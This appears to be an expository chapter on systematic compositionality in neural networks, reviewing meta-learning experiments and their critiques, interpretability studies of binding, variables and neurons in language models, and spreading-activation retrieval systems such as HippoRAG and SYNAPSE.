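Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. In each episode, the network received a question and up to 14 solved examples as one long sequence. For instance, the sequence might begin with the question "lug fep", followed by examples showing that "dax" is red, "lug" is blue, and "dax fep" is red, red, red. The network then had to produce blue, blue, blue. In the next episode "fep" might be a colour and "dax" a function,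 so it was useful for the weights to store a way of working out meanings from the examples in the input, rather than the meanings themselves. "Dax" became something like a variable whose value the examples supplied. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network had to learn each new language from its input alone.

Twenty-five people tried the same kind of problem. They studied 14 examples and answered 10 questions with the examples still on the screen, and 80.7% of their answers were right. The network averaged 82.4% when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got every question right.

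Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human mistakes by replacing some of the correct answers in training with typical human errors, such as translating every word as one disc, about as often as people made them. This makes the close match between 80.7% and 82.4% less impressive. Predicting which answers people would give is a better test. The network did this well, but no better than a symbolic program that had the rules and the same human biases built in. The network had a clear advantage only in a second experiment, in which people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without any examples. After training on most participants' guesses, it predicted the other participants' guesses much better than the program did.

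Lake and Baroni also used meta-learning on SCAN and COGS, swapping the meanings of words of the same type from one episode to the next. These are the percentages of wrong answers, averaged over five runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random test commands | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, "jump" in new commands | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
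| COGS, familiar structures with new word uses | 6.08 | 0.87 |

The same transformer went from almost complete failure on "jump" to almost complete success, so its design was not the obstacle. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a related result with colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network could handle combinations missing from its examples, and, like people, it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

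Lake and Baroni concluded from these results that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also reported that the method got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer action sequences than those in training, and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. They count these as failures of productivity, which they treat as largely separate from systematicity. They add that the network handles a new language only if it resembles the languages in training, and that it cannot produce a symbol outside its fixed vocabulary, which is the problem Marcus raised with "Dweezil".

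### A hundred new questions

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's examples and changed the questions. They used the most systematic version of the network, which had trained without human mistakes. They generated 100 random questions and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

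They then examined the question "red surround green after green thrice", given here with English words in place of the invented functions. "Green" stands for a colour word that the examples show only on its own. The correct answer is green, green, green, red, green, red. In Lake and Baroni's original test, the network had correctly answered "green surround green after green thrice", which differs by one word. It answered the new question correctly in only 46% of the assignments. In another 24%, its answer fits a different way of grouping the words, so it is debatable whether those are errors. The answers in the remaining 30% fit no reading of the question.

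Accuracy also depended on the held-out colour, which should make no difference in a language of arbitrary words. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. In correspondence with Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake suggested shuffling the order of the examples, in case the network had trouble with one particular order. Shuffling raised accuracy to 41% for yellow and 64% overall. This partly answers the objection, but it also shows that the network is affected by the order of the examples, which should be irrelevant too.

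Goodale and Mascarenhas's most telling experiment changed the number of times that "thrice" repeats a disc. The rules in training had always produced between two and eight discs. Within that range, accuracy fell as the number rose, and the network failed at both one and nine. Repeating a disc once means returning it unchanged, so 28 years after Marcus's article a network was still failing to learn the identity function. With rules outside the range, the network failed even when the question was among its solved examples and it only had to copy the answer. They also trained a new network on rules shorter and longer than four, but none of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

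Lake and Baroni's 2023 article had already said that the method fails on languages unlike those in training, which is a partial defence. It applies to the rules that repeat a disc once or nine times, but not to the 25 questions that the network never got right, because those used the same rules and examples as the original test. People got about a fifth of the original questions wrong, so a stronger defence would be that they might fail on these 25 too. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to imagine someone who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times", but nobody has tested people on these questions.

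### Three verdicts from 2025

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, conclude that neural networks still have no human-like systematic compositionality. They point out that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages use a combination of functions that had already occurred in training, if we ignore the particular words and colours. The network could have memorised these combinations and used the examples only to match words to functions.

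They also ran a trained network ten times on every question in these languages, and in the three worst cases it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst case, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "three times", although the examples distinguished them. These are the three lowest scores out of 200, so they show that the network can fail badly but not how often it does. The file Woydt and colleagues name also appears to be the version trained on human mistakes, which would explain some of the errors. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results do not have this weakness.

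Woydt and colleagues think the underlying fault is that the network answers in one pass and never checks the rule it has inferred against the examples, as a person would. They favour hybrids of symbolic and neural processing, and see progress in language models that learn to reason in several steps before answering.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* acknowledges a gap in compositionality between networks and people but calls it "smaller than ever before". Much of the evidence comes from large language models, which can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Griffiths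 and colleagues concede that a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly. But they point out that people are not perfectly systematic either, and they want to hold models and people to the same standard.

Psychologists used to infer that the mind contains symbols from people's ability to combine ideas. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this ability is no longer enough evidence on its own, because networks without built-in symbols now have much of it. The successful networks were trained on language, computer code and mathematics, all of which are symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may describe the problem that people and networks have to solve, while something less discrete solves it.

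These two verdicts conflict less than their titles suggest. Woydt and colleagues examined a network with about 1.4 million weights, trained on a single artificial task, so its failures are little evidence about models many thousands of times larger. Vegner and colleagues identify a different weakness in the evidence from large models. Showing that a network is strongly systematic requires knowing that a word never occurred in a given position during training, which nobody can check for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Hadley's scale is therefore easier to apply to small, specially trained networks than to the models with the most impressive abilities. Vegner and colleagues also recommend looking inside the models, because nearly all these tests measure behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations.

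### Right once and right every time

Another approach ignores novelty and tests whether a model that can solve one problem can also solve close variants of it. This is nearer to the original claim that being able to think one thought goes with being able to think others. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models this way in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the same logic. The questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph or reordering a string of letters, are easy for most people.

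Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of individual answers right, and every family had at least one question they could solve. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts at each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92%.

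Some of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, about 61% of runs would succeed (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. A model that lacked some ability should fail on a whole family, so this looks like the patchy competence that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind has. However, different models tend to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. That question was probably harder in some way that its writers had not noticed,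 so the four questions were not equivalent.

Most of the errors also have little to do with combining symbols. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A model may apply a rule correctly to two pictures and still get one answer wrong because it miscounted the objects. On questions about arithmetic, sorting and following rules, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 16 times in a row in 98% of families.

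That kind of reliability often depends on how much a model reasons. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on these rule-based families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Some other models lost very little overall. For Gemini 4 Carbon, at least, the result supports Woydt and colleagues' view that one quick pass is a poor way to apply a rule. It also resembles the distinction O'Reilly and colleagues draw in people between quick answers that depend on content and slower ones that follow the form of a problem.

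The models, too, sometimes rely on familiar content and miss the detail that matters. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. People also do this. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

The 86% has no comparable human figure, because four people answered each original question once, and nobody attempted the variants or had to be right 16 times. People were right 91% of the time on the original questions kept in the test, but Kelly and colleagues had already removed those that more than one of the four got wrong. They had also chosen questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the test harder for models than an ordinary sample of easy questions. Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models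 almost always got right.

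## Symbol-like parts inside trained language models

If training alone produces variables and bindings in a language model, nobody needs to build them in by hand. Interpretability researchers look for them directly, because a test score cannot show whether a model has them. The researchers record the model's activations, change some of them partway through a computation, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts.

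### How attention moves information

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token in its input, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each layer adds to these vectors. A block of ordinary neurons processes each vector separately, while attention heads carry information from one position to another.

Each head has learned weights that turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. At position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query with the key at each position *j* up to that point, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

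output at *i* = Σ shareᵢⱼ × valueⱼ, with shareᵢⱼ proportional to e^(queryᵢ · keyⱼ).

Suppose the query has a dot product of 3 with the key at "Thailand" and 0 with the key at "France". Since e³ is about 20 and e⁰ is 1, about 95% of the output comes from "Thailand" and 5% from "France".

This is a weighted sum, like the one in a spreading-activation network, but the head recalculates its weights for every input from the vectors' contents. It can link "Bob" to "Thailand" in one text and to "France" in the next, without a permanent link to either. It also passes on a whole vector, so the receiving position gets content as well as signal strength.

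### Tags for people and places

A language model might be given a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, followed by a question about Bob's city. An attention head can pick out "Thailand" only if the vector for "Thailand" contains something that connects it with Bob. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand", and a different matching pair to the vectors for "Alice" and "France".

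These tags resemble ROBIN's signatures, except that the model learns them. Adding a tag to a word's vector is enough because each word has its own vector, whereas Smolensky needed multiplication because all his bindings shared one set of units.

To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. They then used that difference to exchange the tags and leave everything else in the vectors alone. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text:

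| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries only | 0% | 3% |
| people only | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Either exchange alone makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Making both exchanges restores the original answers, so the changes don't merely damage the model. Random vectors of the same size have almost no effect.

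The tags are continuous, and if two are too similar, accuracy falls to about 50%, much as SHRUTI confuses two people whose pulses are too close together. The tags also transfer fairly well between tasks. In texts with three people, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the countries task, compared with 88% for the countries task's own tags and 33% for chance. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that the model solved by a different mechanism.

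With only two or three pairs, a tag might just mean "second in the list". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations that encodes an entity's position in the list. Moving an activation along this direction makes the model give an attribute that belongs to a different entity.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order isn't enough in longer lists. Their method works like this. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They take the vector at the last word of the second text and put it in the same place in the first. The new answer indicates what the vector contained:

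- "Jam" means that it contained a position, the second pair.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name in the question, Ann.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.

In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two signals. Those two each favour a single item, while the positional signal spreads over neighbouring items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that adds the three signals and fitted their strengths to a model with two billion weights. The formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely.

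The model needs a direct pointer because attention only carries information forwards. When the model reads "Ann" in "Ann loves pie", it has not yet reached "pie", so the vector for "Ann" cannot contain it. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model must first find a pointer to "Ann" and then use it to retrieve the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by taking a vector from a text whose answer was "cod" and copying it into the model's run on another text, which did not contain that word. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which had no target in the new text, and the later one held the word itself.

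This comes close to a hybrid in the strict sense, although nobody designed it as one. The pointers pick out particular items, as symbols do, and their graded strengths boost and suppress one another until one answer is the most probable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

### Variables for a pattern

Unlike a binding, which connects two particular things, a rule needs variables that can stand for anything. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns such as ABA and ABB to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-70B completed the same kind of pattern correctly 95% of the time when the patterns were made of randomly chosen words. After "lamp fig lamp" and "rope sun rope",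 for example, the correct continuation of "chair milk" is "chair".

Yang and colleagues describe three stages, each carried out by different attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads work in the early layers. At the second "lamp", the query matches the key of the first "lamp". The value that comes back represents mainly the first word's place in the example, not its identity. The result acts as a variable, A.
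2. Symbolic induction heads work in the middle layers. At the end of the prompt, they draw on the variables at the ends of the two examples and predict that the next variable is A.
3. Retrieval heads work in the later layers. They find the word that has the role of A in the current example and bring back "chair".

To separate variables from words, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same word ended an example but had a different role. For example, "lamp" is A in "lamp fig lamp" and B in "fig lamp lamp". Copying the output of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other rule. Disabling the most important heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas the researchers had to disable almost all the control heads to get the same effect. Each experiment used only 20 prompts, a small sample,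 but the two methods gave consistent results.

Earlier work had found induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. Most heads that scored highly on that task were not symbolic induction heads (the correlation was 0.13), so the model does not solve the problem just by continuing familiar word sequences.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why content affects language models' reasoning, as it affects people's on the Wason task. The model can copy and compare A and B, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can also combine variables into larger expressions such as "A because (B and C)". Classical symbols must be able to combine in this way.

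### What the training data has to supply

Chalmers left it to connectionists to explain how systematicity develops. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to look for the conditions that produce symbolic mechanisms.

They averaged the difference between the two rules' activations at the last word of the example, then added that average to the activations for new prompts. The "flip rate" is how often this made the model give the other rule's answer.

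| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| words that only ever fill one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The models with 100 words and two rules solved new problems correctly despite a flip rate of 5%. They had learned a statistical shortcut, and developed the symbolic mechanism only after much more training. This supports Goodale and Mascarenhas's point that a good score does not show how a network gets its answers. When every word had a fixed role in training, a model with a 100-word vocabulary failed when the roles were reversed, but models with larger vocabularies did not.

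The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of attention that seem suited to handling variables, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a plain network without attention, which reached 100% in all five runs but took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. In a second task, matching people with attributes, both designs again reached 100%.

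The evidence for variables is weaker here than in Llama3-70B, because with two rules, an internal switch indicating which one applied would also produce a high flip rate. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They applied the rule by rotating the vectors for the two roles, somewhat like the four weights that exchange John and Mary in a tensor product. Li and Webb do not know how the network without attention applies the rule. Their random words are much more evenly mixed than the language a child hears, so people may not learn under the conditions that worked for these networks.

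### From Dallas to Austin

These studies start with a hypothesis about one mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead used attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches a particular answer without requiring researchers to specify the steps in advance. They trained a second network to imitate the neuron blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with about 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they held the attention shares fixed and calculated each active feature's contribution to each later one, again as activation times weight.

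One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" excite features for "Texas", while features for "capital" excite features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then excite features that make it more likely to say "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributes.

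Lindsey and colleagues tested the "Texas" step by replacing its activity with that of "California" features, recorded from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas, this is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

Features also inhibit one another. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress these default features. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so the model responds that it doesn't know which sport he plays. When Lindsey and colleagues activated those features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

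Such a graph resembles a spreading-activation network in its named nodes, its positive and negative links, and the sum it uses. But Quillian coded his links by hand from a dictionary, while training produces the weights here. The researchers name the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly, and they often group several features under one name. Deleting the label "Texas" from the diagram would not change the model's answer, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. Activation also passes through the layers only once, so the network never settles into a stable state.

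Quillian's program searched the same network for every pair of words, but the model's graph changes with each prompt because the attention shares and active features change. Because the method holds the attention shares fixed, the graph also doesn't show how the attention heads select their sources, which binding depends on. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

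### What single neurons represent in 2026

Anthropic used a second network because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Its earlier paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had concluded that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation was superposition, a distributed code in which no single neuron has a clear meaning. On this account, a network has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons that also take part in other combinations.

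Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's computations through its own neurons gives results as sparse as tracing them through learned features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He estimates that about 7% more have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

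Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He says his figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one meaning. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations gives it more meanings.

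*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, offers firmer evidence from a different Qwen model. This model sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have multiple, unrelated meanings.

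*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in texts about John the Ripper, a tool that cracks passwords, and in texts about who wrote the Gospel of John. It promotes the word "John" in both, though the topics seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

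These findings weaken the assumption that the units of a distributed code must be unreadable, but they don't show that language models use localist codes. A localist code needs a unit for each concept, and units can each have a meaning without meeting that requirement. The "John" neuron has a clear function, yet it represents neither the tool nor the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The closest match among the older schemes is Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's table of apes, where a microfeature such as "has hands" is easy to understand but it takes several to represent a chimpanzee.

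The number of neurons involved in each prediction also favours a distributed code. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a researcher or group, applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% increase in error to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This counts against the idea that each prediction depends on only a few active nodes, but not against Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

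Any method that labels parts of a network calls for more general caution. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show it responding to human emotions. This objection is weaker against the binding experiments, because exchanging tags produced specific predicted answers and random vectors did not. It applies more to Cammarata's percentages, which depend on judgements about whether a neuron's activations belong together.

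Some neurons provide the "handle" that Hinton and colleagues associated with localist units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap select neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then use them to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The same neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so a neuron can be useful for steering a concept without fully representing it.

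## Spreading activation as a memory for language models

A language model can bind people to places within a prompt, but it keeps nothing once the conversation ends. Retraining it on new facts is slow and can degrade what it learned earlier. Developers therefore store documents and past conversations outside the model and add the relevant parts to the prompt when someone asks a question. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, turns the question and every stored passage into vectors and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

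This works poorly when no single passage resembles the whole question. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" One passage may mention that Thomas Südhof is at Stanford and another that he studies Alzheimer's, but each competes with passages about thousands of other people. In a network of named nodes, "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" both send activation to Südhof, just as three cues converged on Genghis Khan.

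### A network that nobody codes by hand

Quillian coded his network by hand, but HippoRAG uses a language model to build one. The model lists the names in each passage, then writes triples, each consisting of two nodes and the relation between them. GPT-3.5 produced 107,448 distinct triples and 91,729 nodes from 11,656 passages. HippoRAG also links nodes whose names have similar vectors, so that two spellings of one name are connected. Adding a document requires new nodes and links but no retraining.

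Extracting names and triples introduces a new source of error, and most of HippoRAG's mistakes begin there. Activation cannot cross a link that the extractor left out. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with REBEL, a specialised extractor that found half as many triples, the share of needed passages that ranked in the top five fell from 72.9% to 58.4%, averaged over three benchmarks. Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did almost as well as GPT-3.5, at 72.5%.

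Designers also still make some of the decisions about what to represent. Glybovets and Makarov (2026), in *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs*, let their extractor create nodes only for people, organisations, locations, events and works, so activation can't single out dates, nationalities or professions. A wrong link may do more harm than a missing one. Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, warns that if the extractor records a sequence of events as cause and effect, the system will reconstruct a confident but false causal chain. Quillian could check each of his links, but 107,448 triples are too many for anyone to check.

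### SYNAPSE step by step

*SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a network from a long conversation. Each turn (a user's message and its reply) becomes a node. After every five turns, a language model extracts people, preferences and events as concept nodes, and SYNAPSE links each concept to those five turns. It also links each turn to the next. The language model names relations such as HAS_INTEREST, but the spreading equation uses only numerical weights, so renaming a relation would not change which nodes become active.

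When a question arrives, SYNAPSE does the following:

1. **Seeding.** One search looks for the question's exact words and another for similar meanings. The nodes they find start with an activation proportional to their similarity to the question.
2. **Spreading.** Each node keeps half its activation and receives 0.8 × weight × sender's activation ÷ sender's fan over each incoming link. The fan is the sender's number of outgoing links.
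3. **Inhibition.** SYNAPSE compares each node with the seven most active ones, adds up the amounts by which they exceed it, and subtracts 0.15 times the total. Negative results become zero.
4. **Sigmoid.** The result *u* becomes the new activation, 1 / (1 + e^(−5(*u* − 0.5))), which always lies between 0 and 1.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 three times. Take the question "What happened with the man Kendall met on the ski trip?" in an invented graph with far fewer links than a real one. "Kendall" starts at 1 and has four links, "ski trip" starts at 0.8 and has two, and every link has a weight of 0.8. The first iteration gives:

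| Node | Start | After spreading | After inhibition | After sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ski trip | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| turn: Kendall meets Mark on the trip | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| turn: buying skis | 0 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| turn: a dentist's appointment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The turn about Mark gets activation from both starting nodes, and its activation already exceeds that of "ski trip". In the second iteration, this turn activates the node "Mark". In the third, "Mark" activates a much later turn in which Kendall mentions a break-up, which can happen even if that later turn shares no words with the question. SYNAPSE's average score on its benchmark falls from 40.5 to 37.7 with only two iterations, and is 40.1 with four.

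The last row shows that the sigmoid gives a value of 0.08 even to a node that nothing has reached. SYNAPSE refuses to answer if its top node is below 0.12, which is not far above that floor. In the published tests, the refusals still raise the score from 67.2 to 96.6 on questions about things that never came up, and SYNAPSE wrongly refuses only about 2% of ordinary questions.

Finally, SYNAPSE ranks the nodes by a weighted sum of similarity to the question (0.5), activation (0.3) and PageRank (0.2), which here measures a node's general importance. The language model receives the top 30 nodes.

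### What each part adds

Jiang and colleagues tested SYNAPSE on LoCoMo, a set of fictional conversations averaging 16,000 tokens, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer.

| Version | Several facts | Time | Open-ended | Single fact | Reported average | Average with equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
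| Full system | 35.7 | 50.1 | 25.9 | 48.9 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| No division by fan | 30.2 | 48.5 | 16.8 | 47.5 | 36.1 | 36.3 |
| No decay | 34.8 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 48.2 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| No activation dynamics | 31.2 | 23.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 30.5 | 32.1 |
| Vectors only | 27.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

The last column weights every row the same way, which the reported averages do not. The full system's reported average weights each category by its number of questions, but those in the bottom two rows match a plain mean of the four scores. Using the same weights reduces the gain over vectors alone from 15.3 points to 13.2, which is still large.

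Dividing by fan, which Anderson proposed to explain human reaction times, is useful here. Without it, "Kendall" would send its full strength to every turn linked to her, however many there were. Removing the division hurts performance most on the open-ended questions.

The decay ablation is weak evidence that gradual forgetting keeps a memory up to date. Jiang and colleagues say that without decay the system can't tell current facts from obsolete ones, but this decay halves a node's activation at each of the three iterations for one question, whatever the node's date. Dates affect activation only through the weights of links between turns. Reducing the decay from 0.5 to 0.3 slightly raised the score on questions about time, to 51.2, so the published equations don't explain why the score fell to 14.2 with no decay.

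SYNAPSE's lead over its closest rival, the graph memory Zep, is also small, at 40.5 to 39.7. The lead was statistically significant in a test on 500 questions, but it was measured with a small model on a single benchmark. When a language model graded the answers for meaning instead of wording, SYNAPSE still came first with 80.7 out of 100. However, Zep scored only 49.0, and ENGRAM, whose F1 was only 19.3, came second with 77.6. The question counts are also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues count 841 questions as needing several facts, while *MAGMA* (2026) lists the same 841 as single-fact. Swapping the two counts would change the averages to 45.3 for SYNAPSE and 44.3 for Zep.

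### Steering activation with the question

HippoRAG spreads activation by personalised PageRank and at every step returns half of it to the nodes named in the question. These nodes start with less activation if many passages mention them, which serves much the same purpose as dividing by fan. A passage's score is the total activation of the nodes it mentions.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tried replacing PageRank with simpler rules. PageRank found 72.9% of the needed passages in the top five, compared with 56.2% when they used only the question's own nodes and 59.2% when they also gave a small fixed share of the activation to those nodes' neighbours. Graded activation therefore improves retrieval. HippoRAG found far more of the passages than the best plain vector search on 2WikiMultiHopQA (89.1% against 68.2%) and slightly more on MuSiQue (51.9% against 49.2%), two sets of questions that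 require combining facts. It did slightly worse on HotpotQA, which requires less combining.

In HippoRAG, the question determines where activation starts but not which links it follows. *SA-RAG* (Pavlović, Krész and Hajdu, 2026; first published in December 2025) sets the weight of each link by comparing the question with a description of the relation. The wording of that description therefore affects what becomes active, unlike in HippoRAG or SYNAPSE.

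In an example for SA-RAG, the question is what the capital is of the county bordering the one where Erik Jensen was born. Activation should spread from Jensen to Appleton, Outagamie County, Brown County and Green Bay. When relations containing "born" or "border" have higher weights, Green Bay's activation reaches 0.66. But SA-RAG caps activation at 1 and does not divide it by a node's number of links, so five nodes reach the cap, including John C. Petersen, a man irrelevant to the question. SA-RAG then fetches every passage that mentions a node with activation above 0.5, unless the passage is too unlike the question.

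A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, with two small models, phi4 and gemma3, producing them:

| Method | MuSiQue, phi4 | MuSiQue, gemma3 | 2Wiki, phi4 | 2Wiki, gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search, 30 passages | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.545 | 0.584 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.421 | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.615 |
| SA-RAG | 0.449 | 0.443 | 0.584 | 0.649 |

No method is best in every case, and on MuSiQue plain search does about as well as spreading activation when it can return 30 passages. Much of activation's benefit comes from leaving text out of the prompt. When Pavlović and colleagues removed the activation stage, the average MuSiQue prompt grew from about 3,300 tokens to 9,500. The score fell from 0.449 to 0.354 with phi4, but only from 0.443 to 0.429 with gemma3, which can take longer prompts.

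Glybovets and Makarov apply the question to nodes instead of links. They multiply the activation arriving at a node by the similarity between the node's description and the question, so activation fades along irrelevant branches. This raised F1 from 34.3 to 41.7 on MuSiQue and from 51.4 to 55.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and made retrieval faster. In a smaller test on MuSiQue, spreading without this weighting scored only two points more than a search with no graph, which suggests that a graph can add little when nothing directs the activation. Their system trails HippoRAG by 15 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, partly because many answers there are dates or nationalities, which their system does not store as nodes. The comparison is loose because HippoRAG's scores come from another study that used a different language model.

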